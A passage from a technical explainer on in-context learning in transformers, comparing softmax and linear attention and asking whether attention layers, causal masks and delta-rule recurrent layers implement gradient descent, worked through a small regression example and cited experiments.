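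Subtracting the mean is harmless in their problems, where the inputs average about zero, but not in the running example, where the first entry of every input is 1. Subtracting the mean input (1, 0.5) leaves (0, −0.5) and (0, 0.5), which removes the constant entry that let the layer learn to add 2. A step with learning rate 0.2 on the centred inputs predicts 0.2 for the test input instead of 2.2. So the paired heads recover a gradient step, but on centred data, and the centring matters whenever the demonstrations share a common feature.

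### Very long prompts

Softmax attention can also reduce to linear attention when the prompt is long. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (Boursier and Boyer, 2026) starts from a known result about tokens drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution. As the number of tokens grows without limit, softmax attention becomes an affine function of the query token (a matrix times the token, plus a constant), however large the scores are.

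The reason is easiest to see with single numbers. Let the tokens be draws from a bell curve centred on 0 with variance 1, serving as both keys and values, and let the query vector be a number $s$. Softmax weights each token $z$ by $\exp(sz)$. Multiplying a bell curve by $\exp(sz)$ gives, after rescaling, the same bell curve centred on $s$, and the average of that curve is $s$. The head outputs exactly its query vector. For tokens with mean $m$ and covariance matrix $\Gamma$, the same calculation gives the output

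$$W_V m + W_V \Gamma\, W_K^{\top} q .$$

This is the small-score formula, with the average value in front and the covariance in place of the sum over centred keys. If the mean $m$ is zero, it equals the infinite-prompt limit of linear attention scaled by $1/L$, where $L$ is the number of prompt tokens. Without that factor, the linear sum would grow with the prompt and have no limit.

How long must the prompt be? Boursier and Boyer bound the average squared difference between the output for $L$ tokens, $T_L$, and the output for infinitely many, $T_\infty$:

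$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert T_L - T_\infty \rVert^2 \;\le\; c_1 \sigma^6\, \frac{\ln L}{L^{\,c_2/\sigma^2}} .$$

The bound covers independent tokens drawn from a mean-zero distribution with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, where $\sigma \ge 1$ measures the spread. The positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the token dimension and the attention matrices. The exponent $c_2/\sigma^2$ can be small, which makes convergence slow. If it were 0.1, making the prompt ten times as long would shrink the factor $1/L^{0.1}$ by only about a fifth.

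Large scores seem to be a problem because tokens far out on the bell curve are rare. For $s = 5$, the limiting output is 5, but only about one token in 3.5 million is larger than 5. A prompt of 1,000 tokens will typically contain nothing much above 3, so the output, which is an average of the tokens, can't be much above 3 either. The same effect limits the answer in the running example, which has two tokens.

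The bound also compares the output for a finite prompt with the output for an infinite one, which is linear only for Gaussian tokens. If each token is instead +1 or −1 with equal probability, which the bound allows, the infinite-prompt output is $\tanh(s)$ and flattens out at 1. More demonstrations would then bring the head closer to $\tanh(s)$, not to linear attention.

Boursier and Boyer prove a similar bound for the gradients, which lets them compare whole training runs. If training on infinitely long prompts reaches some error, training on sufficiently long finite prompts reaches an error at most slightly higher. A softmax layer can therefore get arbitrarily close to perfect predictions on noiseless regression prompts with Gaussian inputs. The theorem requires gradient descent with vanishingly small steps and a particular small initialization, and gives no convergence rate.

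Their experiments used regression problems with five-dimensional inputs and noisy answers. When softmax and linear attention layers had the same random weights, their outputs and gradients grew closer as the prompts got longer. With longer prompts, the two layers' weights also stayed closer together through 500,000 training steps. When the entries of the inputs were correlated, both layers needed longer prompts to approach the lowest possible error, and training was more erratic.

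Prompts made of ordinary text meet few of these conditions. A label depends on the review before it, so the tokens are not independent draws, and their vectors need not be Gaussian with mean zero. The film-review prompt has around 20 tokens before the test input. The result is more useful for transferring proofs about linear attention to softmax, for one family of problems, than as evidence about GPT-3.

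### Softmax against linear attention on the same task

Linear attention does at least as well as softmax attention in only one of the four direct comparisons below, which suggests that softmax attention is more than a noisy version of linear attention.

| Comparison | Task | Linear attention used | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boursier and Boyer | Linear regression, same prompt length in training and testing | Sum divided by $L$ | Linear |
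| He and colleagues | Linear regression, longer prompts in testing | Needs a length factor to adapt | Softmax |
| Dragutinović and colleagues | Classification by the nearest class centre | Bare sum | Softmax |
| Duranthon and colleagues | Regression on one relevant token, no demonstrations | One plus the score | Softmax |

In Boursier and Boyer's experiments, linear attention had lower error than softmax at every prompt length, and the gap narrowed as the prompts grew. One would expect this when the rule is linear and the prompt length is known. But softmax was more stable to train, and some linear runs failed and had to be restarted from different random weights.

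He and colleagues' result depends on the $1/N$ factor. A linear head trained on prompts with 40 demonstrations has a learning rate for that length built into its matrices. Given 80, it adds up twice as many terms and takes a step about twice as large, so a learning rate of 0.88 becomes about 1.76 and the predictions overshoot. Softmax prevents this because its denominator grows with the prompt.

For classification, Dragutinović and colleagues placed five class centres at random on a sphere, gave each input the label of the nearest centre, and trained one-head layers on prompts of 100 labelled inputs. The trained linear heads behaved almost exactly like one gradient step on cross-entropy, and the softmax heads behaved mostly like one kernel step with the adaptive learning rate. The linear heads did poorly on classes that occupied a small, dense region. Even when the test input was among the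 demonstrations, many fairly close inputs with another label could outweigh it. A few softmax heads unexpectedly learned to attend to the most distant demonstrations to rule out their labels.

They then tested softmax's two advantages, the adaptive learning rate and the trainable kernel width, separately. A softmax head with its kernel width fixed at 1 kept the adaptive learning rate but gained little from it. A kernel gradient step with the best width and a fixed learning rate matched the full softmax head's accuracy, but its loss was higher because its predictions were less confident. So the exponential, which lets training choose the width, accounts for most of the accuracy, and the denominator mainly improves the confidence. Raising the fixed learning rate would not have closed the gap in loss, since it also makes the wrong answers more confident.

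Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025) studied a retrieval task in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*. Each prompt is a sequence of random vectors, and the answer depends on just one, which the layer has to recognise by its alignment with a hidden direction. With unlimited training data, softmax attention reaches the lowest error any method could achieve, and linear attention can't. They also tested one function with normalization but no exponential and another with neither, and they attribute the gap to both the exponential and the normalization. The task favours softmax somewhat by design, because the probability that a given vector is the relevant one is a softmax of the alignments. With limited data, softmax is no longer optimal but still beats linear attention.

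Duranthon and colleagues also reproduce an earlier comparison of language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Models that replaced softmax attention with another form of attention or with recurrent layers did about as well as softmax transformers on tests of language ability, but were consistently worse at finding a fact in a long text. None of these models used the plain sum of the dual form, so the comparison is indirect. But copying the label of a similar demonstration is also a kind of retrieval, and a linear head is poorly suited to it because it adds up every demonstration in proportion to its score.

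## What changes when the model reads demonstrations in order?

A single attention layer does not resemble online gradient descent, even though the causal mask makes a language model read its demonstrations in order. The order of the demonstrations affects online gradient descent but not a batch gradient step.

### One layer ignores the order

In the regression example, the test token comes last, so it can attend to both demonstrations even with a causal mask. Without position codes, the linear head's output is the sum of 0.4 from the demonstration (1,0) and 1.8 from (1,1). Swapping the demonstrations only reorders the terms, so the output is 2.2 in either order, with or without the mask. Order doesn't affect softmax attention either, because its numerator and denominator are both sums over tokens.

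The mask does change the demonstrations' own outputs. The first demonstration can't attend to the second, so its output contains no information about the second. But the test token attends to the demonstrations as they entered the layer, so this difference can't affect it until the next layer. If a model's answer depends on the order of single-token demonstrations, the cause must be position codes or the use of more than one layer.

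Demonstrations in real text also differ from those in most of the theory because neighbours tend to resemble each other. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, worked out the effect for a simplified linear-attention model that learns regression in context. If the test input is independent of the demonstrations, $\ell$ correlated demonstrations are worth only

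$$\ell_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1+\rho}{k_2+\rho}\,\ell$$

independent ones. Here $\rho$ is the variance of the noise in the answers. To get $k_2$, add up each demonstration's squared correlations with all the demonstrations, including itself, and average the totals. Uncorrelated demonstrations have $k_2 = 1$. With $k_2 = 3$ and no noise, 60 demonstrations do the work of 20. This is not an effect of order, since shuffling the same 60 leaves $k_2$ and the layer's answer unchanged. If the test input resembles the demonstrations before it, the error falls, and Letey and colleagues found that it falls much more with softmax than with linear attention.

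### The term that attention lacks

Online gradient descent on squared error applies the delta rule to one demonstration after another:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \eta\,(y_t - W_{t-1}x_t)\otimes x_t .$$

In the regression example, the first step adds $0.2 \cdot 2\,(1,0) = (0.4, 0)$ to the weights. These weights predict 0.4 for the second demonstration, so its residual is 2.6 instead of 3, and the second step adds $0.52\,(1,1)$. The weights end at (0.92, 0.52) and predict 1.96 for the test input. In the other order, the weights end at (0.88, 0.6) and predict 2.08. Both predictions are below the batch step's 2.2.

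Writing out two steps from zero weights shows where the difference comes from:

$$W_2 = \underbrace{\eta\, y_1 \otimes x_1 + \eta\, y_2 \otimes x_2}_{\text{batch step}} \;-\; \eta^2 (x_1 \cdot x_2)\; y_1 \otimes x_2 .$$

The first two terms are the batch step, which linear attention can produce. The last term removes the part of the second answer that the first step already predicts. It contains $x_1 \cdot x_2$, a comparison between two demonstrations, but a linear head at the test token only compares its query with each key. A single layer of plain linear attention therefore can't take online steps, whatever its matrices are.

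The missing term has a factor of $\eta^2$. It lowers the prediction for the first ordering by 11% at a learning rate of 0.2 and by about 1% at 0.02. It is zero if the demonstrations are orthogonal. So when the steps are small or the inputs hardly overlap, online descent nearly matches a batch step and the order hardly matters.

A lower layer could supply the comparison. The second demonstration attends to the first and lowers its own stored answer from 3 to 2.6, and the test token then attends to the corrected value. A third demonstration would need the second's corrected value, and so on, so the chain of corrections grows with the prompt.

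### Stacked layers under a causal mask

Transformers do have further layers, and Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, analysed what the mask does to them. They built on a known construction for linear attention. Each demonstration token holds its input $x_j$ and a slot that starts at the answer $y_j$, while the test token's slot starts at zero. In every layer, each token changes its slot $\delta_j$ by

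$$\delta_j \leftarrow \delta_j - \eta \sum_{i} \delta_i\,(x_i \cdot x_j),$$

where the sum runs over the demonstrations the token may attend to. (Ding and colleagues also divide the step by the number of demonstrations.) The test token never attends to itself, because its slot contains no answer. Its prediction is minus the value in its slot.

They compare two masks. A prefix mask allows all the demonstrations to attend to each other, in both directions. The slots then contain the residuals of one shared weight vector, and each layer takes one more batch step. Under a causal mask, each demonstration attends only to itself and earlier ones. No single weight vector fits all the slots any more, so every position has its own, based on the demonstrations up to that point. These are the predictions for the running example, where the right answer is 4:

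| | 1 layer | 2 layers | Infinitely many layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix mask, either order | 2.2 | 3.24 | 4 |
| Causal mask, (1,0) first | 2.2 | 3.36 | 3.5 |
| Causal mask, (1,1) first | 2.2 | 3.48 | 5 |

In this example, the causal mask gives the better answers with two layers, but as the number of layers grows, its answers converge to wrong values that depend on the order of the demonstrations. The first demonstration attends only to itself, so the error in its slot reaches zero once the weights fit that demonstration alone. The error in the second slot then reaches zero by correcting what remains, without revising the first correction.

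Ding and colleagues prove that these limits are the weights of online gradient descent with learning rate $1/\lVert x \rVert^2$, which is just large enough to fit each new example exactly. If (1,0) comes first, the weights go from (0,0) to (2,0) and then to (2.5, 0.5). The final weights correctly predict 3 for the second demonstration, but they predict 2.5 for the first, where the answer is 2.

The result that a causal model performs online gradient descent holds only for hand-built weights in the limit of infinitely many layers. With one layer, the causal stack takes exactly a batch step, and with any larger finite number of layers it generally matches neither batch nor online gradient descent.

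Ding and colleagues also point out that online descent needs a shrinking learning rate to guarantee reaching the best solution, and the rate here does not shrink. However, if the answers contain no noise, each of these steps is a projection that can't move the weights further from the true rule. In the example, the distance to (2,1) falls from 2.24 to 1 and then to 0.71. With noisy answers, the weights would keep shifting to fit the noise in the latest example.

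### How much the mask costs

Ding and colleagues ran the hand-built layers on noiseless regression problems with 16-entry inputs and 40 demonstrations, averaging the results over 64 prompts. Under both masks, the error on the demonstrations fell at a steady rate with each layer. On the test inputs, the error fell just as fast under the prefix mask but stayed above 0.1 under the causal mask. They also computed the infinite-depth limit for longer prompts. The causal error fell below 0.01 only with more than 100 demonstrations, and it needed even more when the inputs had a nonzero mean. This fits the account above, because inputs with a common component overlap more, so each correction disturbs the earlier ones more.

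They also trained ordinary 24-layer softmax transformers from scratch under each mask, then compared larger language models. The table shows some of the results.

| Test | Prefix mask | Causal mask |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, squared error | 0.0025 | 0.016 |
| Nonlinear regression, squared error | 0.00009 | 0.0029 |
| Three-way classification, error rate | 27.6% | 32.1% |
| MMLU (exam questions), largest T5 model, accuracy | 39.5% | 30.5% |
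| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), largest T5 model, accuracy | 35.8% | 32.0% |
| MMLU, PaLM 2 Unicorn, accuracy | 81.4% | 78.0% |

The T5 comparison is the fairest language-model test because Ding and colleagues pretrained a separate model from scratch for each mask, then gave both the same further training. The gap on MMLU grew with model size, from 0.8 points to 9. For PaLM 2, they only fine-tuned existing models, which Google had pretrained on a mixture of objectives. They do not claim that a prefix mask would help a model pretrained with only the causal mask, such as those in the GPT family.

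Shuffling the demonstrations during training is a simpler remedy. It cut the causal model's classification error from 32.1% to 26.2%, about the same as the prefix model's 26.1%. It helped less on linear regression, where the causal model's error remained about four times the prefix model's.

The language-model results are also only loosely connected to the theory. In the theory, a demonstration is one token, so the causal mask only hides later demonstrations. In text, it also hides the end of a sentence from its beginning, which could hurt even a model that does nothing like gradient descent. Ding and colleagues separated the two effects by fine-tuning PaLI-X, a model with 55 billion weights that processes images and text, to write captions after four examples under different masks. The captions scored 106.7 with a prefix mask, 104.8 when each example could attend only to itself and earlier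 examples, and 102.3 with a fully causal mask. Hiding later examples lowered the score by 1.9 points, and hiding later tokens within an example lowered it by another 2.5. With eight examples, the drops were 1.5 and 1.1. Reading the examples in order therefore accounts for only about half of the loss.

### What order sensitivity rules out

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, use order as evidence against the gradient-descent account. They consider algorithms that use the demonstrations to update the pretrained weights. Such an algorithm is equivalent to in-context learning if, for every test input, the updated model gives the same output as the original model with the demonstrations in its prompt. Reordering the demonstrations must therefore change both outputs by the same amount. But a batch gradient step gives the same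 weights in every order, while language models are sensitive to order. They conclude that in-context learning is not gradient descent, and extend the argument to the idea that the model updates only a smaller implicit model inside itself.

The theorem is correct, but it only excludes algorithms that ignore order. Online gradient descent depends on order, and so does the causal stack of Ding and colleagues when it has two or more layers. Shen and colleagues concede that one published construction for transformers processes the demonstrations one at a time and so allows for order effects. They also give the causal mask as a reason to expect sensitivity to order, but the mask alone isn't enough, because a single layer with the mask still ignores order.

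The case against order-sensitive versions therefore rests on their experiment. They gave LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, eight demonstrations from AGNews, a news classification dataset, in ten different orders. For each order they recorded the model's probability for every possible next token, and they measured how much these probabilities varied across the orders. They then fine-tuned the model on the same demonstrations and measured the same variation without the demonstrations in the prompt. They repeated the fine-tuning with batch gradient descent, with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes each step on a few examples, and with Adam.

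In-context learning was much more sensitive to order than any of the three. The same pattern appeared with two other language models, GPT-J and Qwen-7B, with batches of one, two and four examples, and with fine-tuning limited to the value matrix of a single layer.

This counts against the idea that in-context learning resembles standard fine-tuning, but the comparison with SGD and Adam has a weakness. Shen and colleagues trained for 200 passes over the eight demonstrations, measuring every 20 passes, whereas a model reads its prompt once. Repeated passes weaken the effect of order, because later passes keep correcting the results of earlier ones. They report that sensitivity to order declines as training goes on. Their learning rates, between 0.00001 and 0.0005, may also have been too small for order to have much effect in one pass. In the regression example, the two orders differ by 0.12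 after one online pass at learning rate 0.2, but by 1.5 when each step fits its example exactly. A fairer test of the online account would use one pass in prompt order, as in Dai and colleagues' fine-tuning, at a range of learning rates.

The language model's high sensitivity to the order of demonstrations is not evidence for online descent either, because the model is biased towards answers near the end of the prompt. Shen and colleagues also compared the accuracy and predicted words of in-context learning and gradient descent, but this comparison is more relevant to fine-tuning in general than to order.

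### A regression problem at every token

A causal mask is a natural fit for a different kind of task, in which the model has to predict every token and not just the last one. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers to continue sequences of vectors $s_1, s_2, \dots$ in which each vector is a fixed matrix times the previous one, plus noise. Every sequence has a new random matrix, so the model can't memorise it and has to infer it from the sequence. Each pair of neighbouring vectors serves as a demonstration, with $s_{t'}$ as the input and $s_{t'+1}$ as the answer. At position $t$, the squared-error loss over all pairs so far is

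$$L_t(\Phi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2 ,$$

and the next prediction is $\Phi s_t$.

One causal layer of linear attention can provably take a batch gradient step on $L_t$ at every position at once. The causal mask gives each position the correct training set, because the tokens visible at position $t$ are exactly the ones used in $L_t$. The layer does not pass weights from one position to the next. Suppose a sequence starts 1, 2, 4, doubling each time, and the learning rate is 0.1. At the second position there is one pair, and a step from zero gives $\Phi = 0.1 \cdot 2 \cdot 1 = 0.2$. At the third position there are two pairs, and a step from zero gives $\Phi = 0.1\,(2 \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot 2) = 1$. Online descent would have continued from 0.2 and reached 0.92.

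This construction needs tokens that contain the current vector, the previous one and an initial prediction. Trained models build such tokens themselves. When von Oswald and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on one vector per token, the first layer learned to copy the previous vector into the current token.

Stacking such layers under a causal mask causes the problem that Ding and colleagues describe, because the residuals at earlier positions come from less data. Von Oswald and colleagues avoid it with a second construction, in which the layers leave the earlier residuals unchanged and gradually transform the query vector. A single gradient step at the end then gives the least-squares solution, the weights with the lowest squared error. The layers multiply the query vector by the inverse of $\sum_i x_i \otimes x_i$, with a small penalty on the weights that the following example omits.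 In the regression example, this turns the query vector (1,2) into (−1,3). Its dot products with the two demonstrations are −1 and 2, so linear attention with the plain answers as values returns the correct answer, $2 \cdot (-1) + 3 \cdot 2 = 4$, in either order. The predictions of a deep causal model can thus be completely independent of order, so the mask alone doesn't make language models sensitive to it.

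The evidence that trained models use these algorithms is strongest for the simplest models. A single layer of linear attention, trained to predict the next vector, had almost exactly the same error as one gradient step with the best learning rate and initial weights, and its weight matrices showed the predicted pattern. In six-layer linear models, von Oswald and colleagues replaced each head's 3,200 parameters with a 16-parameter formula, with almost no loss in performance. The formula was hard to interpret, so they trained linear probes, which are simple decoders, on the model's internal vectors. The probes recovered both the next vector and the transformed query vector more accurately in later layers.

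Ordinary softmax transformers with seven layers gave similar results. As the sequence got longer, their error fell almost exactly as it did for seven steps of the second construction. The researchers had tuned the construction for low error, not to copy the transformer, so the agreement wasn't built in. But least squares is close to the best possible method for these sequences, so any good predictor would have a similar error curve. Matching error is also much weaker evidence than equal outputs on every input. The probe results are limited too, because a model may not use the information a probe finds in it.

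von Oswald and colleagues then gave the trained models ordinary regression prompts, with inputs and answers in alternating tokens. Although they had never trained the models on such prompts, the error fell as the number of demonstrations grew. It stayed higher than it could have been, because the models treat every pair of neighbouring tokens as an example. With $n$ demonstrations, they also learn $n-1$ false pairs, each of which links an answer to the unrelated input that follows it. This also made the error rise briefly at the start of the prompt, as it sometimes does in large language models. A learned separator token between demonstrations reduced the error considerably.

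### Layers that learn online by design

Engineers can also build the missing residual term into a layer. Such layers are recurrent, meaning they compress everything they have read into a state of fixed size, here the fast weight matrix $W$, which they update with each token. Some researchers call this test-time training because the model trains $W$ while in use. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) and *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) both sort recent layers by the loss whose gradient they use to update $W$. In the table, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the model usually computes from the current token.

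| Layer | Loss | Update of $W$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | $-v \cdot Wk$ | $W + v \otimes k$ |
| Gated linear attention | The same, plus a penalty on large weights | $\gamma W + \beta\, v \otimes k$ |
| DeltaNet | $\tfrac12\lVert v - Wk\rVert^2$ | $W + \beta\,(v - Wk)\otimes k$ |
| Gated DeltaNet | Squared error, after shrinking $W$ | $\gamma W + \beta\,(v - \gamma Wk)\otimes k$ |
| Mesa layer | Squared error over all pairs so far, plus a penalty | Solved exactly for each query vector |

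Schlag and colleagues proposed DeltaNet, a layer with a corrected update. When its keys are the inputs and its values are the answers, it predicts 1.96 or 2.08 in the regression example with $\beta = 0.2$, depending on the order of the demonstrations, and 3.5 or 5 with $\beta = 1/\lVert k \rVert^2$. A single DeltaNet layer thus reaches the limit that causal linear attention approaches as its number of layers goes to infinity.

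The gate $\gamma$ works like weight decay in ordinary training, shrinking the contribution of all earlier pairs at every step. Yang and colleagues argue that a gate and the delta rule fix different problems. The delta rule replaces the value stored for one key and leaves unrelated keys alone, but it can't quickly clear the memory when the text changes subject. A gate can clear the memory, but it forgets everything at the same rate. To test this, they trained models with 1.3 billion weights and hid one item in a long text for each model to retrieve. Mamba2, a widely used recurrent model, has the gate without the delta rule. The table gives each model's score out of 100 for three kinds of item, with text lengths in tokens.

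| Model | Passkey, 8,000 | Number, 4,000 | Long identifier, 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 (gate only) | 30.4 | 56.2 | 4.6 |
| DeltaNet (delta rule only) | 98.8 | 18.6 | 22.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet (both) | 91.8 | 92.2 | 27.6 |

Gated DeltaNet is the most reliable of the three, although DeltaNet alone does better on passkeys. Fixed-size memory is still a limit, and even Gated DeltaNet's score for numbers falls to 29.6 at 8,000 tokens.

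Other designs change the memory or the optimizer. One replaces $W$ with a small neural network that has a hidden layer, and computes each gradient step on several tokens at a time. Titans, a model from 2024, adds momentum to these steps.

The Mesa layer skips the gradual learning. At every token it finds the weights that minimise the squared error over everything so far, which DeltaNet would generally need many repetitions of each pair to approach. It stores two running sums, $G = \sum_i v_i \otimes k_i$ and $H = \sum_i k_i \otimes k_i$, with older pairs faded by the gate, and returns

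$$G\,(H + \Lambda)^{-1} q ,$$

where the matrix $\Lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is linear attention with a transformed query vector, as in the second construction above. Without the gates, the output doesn't depend on the order of the pairs, since both sums are the same in any order.

The first version of the layer, in the 2023 paper, had to process tokens one at a time, which is slow on modern chips. The MesaNet version finds the transformed query vector with the conjugate gradient method, a standard iterative way of solving linear equations. With zero iterations, it reduces to gated linear attention. Each iteration takes roughly as much computation as another linear-attention layer, and the largest models used 15 or 30 iterations.

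von Oswald and colleagues trained language models with 140 million, 440 million and 1 billion weights that differed only in these layers. At every size, MesaNet had the lowest perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token), ahead of Mamba2, DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and a softmax transformer. It also beat the other recurrent models on tests of in-context learning, so a better optimizer inside the layer does seem to help. But the transformer still did better at recalling specific items from the prompt. The recurrent models gained most of their advantage on tokens early in the text, while the transformer predicted later tokens better.

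## Does an attention layer trained on regression learn a gradient step?

In the regression example, a linear-attention head took a gradient step because we chose its matrices to make it do so, but training might have produced different ones. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) trained one layer of linear attention only on regression prompts, and the layer learned almost the same matrices as a hand-built gradient step. Proofs from the same year show that, if the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, a gradient step is the best that one such layer can do. The result is therefore weaker evidence about transformers in general, because the layer has few alternatives.

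### A gradient step as a change to the answers

A transformer layer can't edit its weights while it reads a prompt, but it can edit tokens. The construction therefore rewrites a gradient step on the weights as a change to the data. If a step changes the weights from $W$ to $W + \Delta W$, the residual of example $i$ becomes

$$y_i - (W + \Delta W)x_i = (y_i - \Delta W x_i) - W x_i .$$

The right-hand side is the residual of the old weights on a new answer, $y_i - \Delta W x_i$. So updating the weights has the same effect on the loss as subtracting the update's prediction from each answer. In the regression example, the step $\Delta W = (1, 0.6)$ predicts 1 and 1.6 for the two demonstrations, so their answers fall from 2 and 3 to 1 and 1.4. The stacked layers that Ding and colleagues analysed use the same trick.

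Each demonstration token holds an input and its answer together, $(x_i, y_i)$. The test token holds its input and minus the starting prediction, $(x, -W_0 x)$. Besides the key, query and value matrices, von Oswald and colleagues write out a projection matrix $P$, which transforms the attention output before the residual connection adds it to the token. (The earlier examples folded $P$ into $W_V$.) For squared error averaged over $N$ demonstrations, the four matrices are

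$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I_x & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ W_0 & -I_y \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N} I ,$$

where $I_x$ and $I_y$ are identity matrices of the sizes of the input and the answer. The key and query matrices keep the input and delete the answer. The value matrix turns a demonstration into $W_0 x_i - y_i$, which is minus its residual. Linear attention then adds

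$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (W_0 x_i - y_i)(x_i \cdot x_j) = -\Delta W x_j$$

to the answer slot of every token $j$ and leaves the inputs alone.

In the regression example, $W_0$ is zero and the learning rate for the averaged loss is 0.4, so $P = 0.2\,I$. The key and query matrices are both diagonal with entries 1, 1, 0, and the only nonzero entry of $W_V$ is −1, in the bottom right corner.

| Token before | Value after projection | Change to the last entry | Token after |
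|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 2) | −0.4 | −1 | (1, 0, 1) |
| (1, 1, 3) | −0.6 | −1.6 | (1, 1, 1.4) |
| (1, 2, 0) | 0 | −2.2 | (1, 2, −2.2) |

Multiplying the test token's last entry by −1 gives the prediction 2.2, as before. The minus sign is needed because the same operation has to lower the demonstrations' answers and raise the prediction. A one-layer model never uses the lowered answers.

The construction also works from nonzero starting weights. For $W_0 = (1,0)$, the layer moves the test token's last entry from −1 to −2.4, so the prediction is 2.4, the same as the earlier result of a squared-error step from those weights. The values are real residuals, which a plain attention head need not have. But they are computed from fixed weights stored in $W_V$, so the layer can't compare the answers with a prediction it has made from the prompt.

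The attention sum also has to exclude the test token if $W_0$ isn't zero. Otherwise, the token's own value, $W_0 x + W_0 x = 2$, would move the prediction from 2.4 to 0.4. Setting $W_0 = 0$ removes the problem, and von Oswald and colleagues report that trained layers satisfy this condition if training starts from small attention weights.

### What training finds

The main experiment used a single linear-attention head, trained on prompts with ten demonstrations, each with a ten-entry input and a one-number answer. Every prompt had its own rule, a weight vector drawn from a standard Gaussian. The input entries were uniform between −1 and 1, and the answers contained no noise. Training used Adam to minimise the squared error on the test input, with 2,048 new prompts at every step so that the layer couldn't succeed by memorising rules.

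They compared the trained layer with the construction, starting from $W_0 = 0$, on 10,000 new tasks. They tuned the construction's learning rate to minimize the loss, not to match the trained layer.

| What they compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Loss on new tasks | The same |
| Difference between predictions | Close to zero |
| Cosine similarity of the implicit weights | Close to 1 |
| Loss on wider input ranges, larger rules and other input distributions | Almost the same |
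| Loss of a layer halfway between the two | The same |

The implicit weights were measured as the sensitivity of the prediction to each entry of the test input. Cosine similarity ignores the size of the step, but a wrong size would show up in the predictions and the loss.

Comparing the weights gives the strongest evidence, since different algorithms can have similar losses. The weights affect the output only through two matrix products, $W_K^\top W_Q$ and $P W_V$, and multiplying one by a nonzero number while dividing the other by it leaves the output unchanged. After correcting for this scale, von Oswald and colleagues found that the trained products matched the construction, and that a layer halfway between the trained layer and the construction performed equally well. Two layers with the same products give the same outputs on every prompt, which is the standard of equivalence that Irie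 and colleagues set.

However, half of the 242 entries in the two products can't affect the prediction, because they multiply the test token's empty answer slot or change output entries that the prediction doesn't use. Training therefore doesn't push them away from their small starting values, so only the match on the other half is informative.

The trained layer also imitates a weak algorithm. On these prompts, one gradient step with the best learning rate removes only about half of the squared error of always guessing zero. Least squares would make no error, because ten noiseless demonstrations normally determine all ten weights of the rule.

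Both the trained layer and the construction quickly become less accurate when the inputs are larger than in training. If we double every input in the regression example and keep the rule, the correct answers double, so the correct answer for the test input becomes 8. But the dot products quadruple, so the prediction grows by a factor of eight, from 2.2 to 17.6. The trained layer fails in the same way, which is good evidence that it uses the same procedure.

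The layer was trained only for a single application, so applying it repeatedly is a further test. Both the trained layer and the construction diverged when their updates were applied in full. When von Oswald and colleagues multiplied each update by 0.75, both lowered the loss steadily over 50 applications. Models with several separately trained layers do better than the same number of plain gradient steps, as the next section discusses.

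### Why a gradient step is the best one layer can do

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proves that every linear-attention layer with the lowest possible error takes one gradient step from zero weights. The proof is for a layer with one head, inputs and rules drawn from a standard Gaussian, and answers with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$.

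The best possible predictor for these prompts is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights:

$$\hat w = \Big(\sum_i x_i \otimes x_i + \sigma^2 I\Big)^{-1} \sum_i y_i x_i .$$

A linear-attention layer can't compute it, because the layer can only add up products of two token entries and has no way to invert a matrix. The proof finds the layer that comes closest:

1. The layer's loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between its implicit weights and $\hat w$.
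2. Reversing the sign of every answer gives an equally likely prompt and reverses $\hat w$. The layer's terms in $x_i \otimes x_i$ and $y_i^2$ don't change sign, so on average they can't help to match $\hat w$. Only the terms in $y_i x_i$ can.
3. Rotating all the inputs also gives an equally likely prompt. No direction is special, so the layer can only multiply $\sum_i y_i x_i$ by a number, $\eta$.

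This leaves $\eta \sum_i y_i x_i$, a gradient step from zero on the summed squared error. Exactly one value of $\eta$ is best.

Step 3 fails when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose the inputs have covariance matrix $\Lambda$ and the answers contain no noise. With many demonstrations, a plain gradient step gives a multiple of $\Lambda w$ instead of the rule $w$. If one input entry has variance 4 and another has variance 1, the step makes the first entry's weight four times too large relative to the second's. The optimal layer corrects this with preconditioned gradient descent, which rescales the step by a matrix close to $\Lambda^{-1}$.

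Mahankali and colleagues prove that the preconditioner is exactly the inverse of the input covariance if the rules' covariance is also that inverse. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) also proves that the optimal single layer takes one preconditioned step. For Gaussian inputs with equal variance in every direction, it finds an optimum of similar structure when ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, replaces softmax.

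The preconditioner is part of the key and query matrices, so it is fixed after training. It reflects the typical spread of the training inputs, and the layer can't re-estimate that spread from a new prompt, even one with thousands of demonstrations. The layer uses the prompt only to infer the rule that maps inputs to outputs.

Mahankali and colleagues then let a random neural network of any depth, instead of a linear rule, generate the answers in each prompt. They required that the distribution of these functions stay the same when the inputs are rotated or the function's sign is reversed. The optimal layer still takes one gradient step on linear regression, possibly with a different learning rate. They attribute this to the architecture, which can't use the more complex structure in the answers. One gradient step is therefore the best such a limited layer can do, even on problems for which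 linear regression is the wrong model. A transformer with more layers can implement other algorithms, so we can't infer which one it uses from this result.

### Where training ends up

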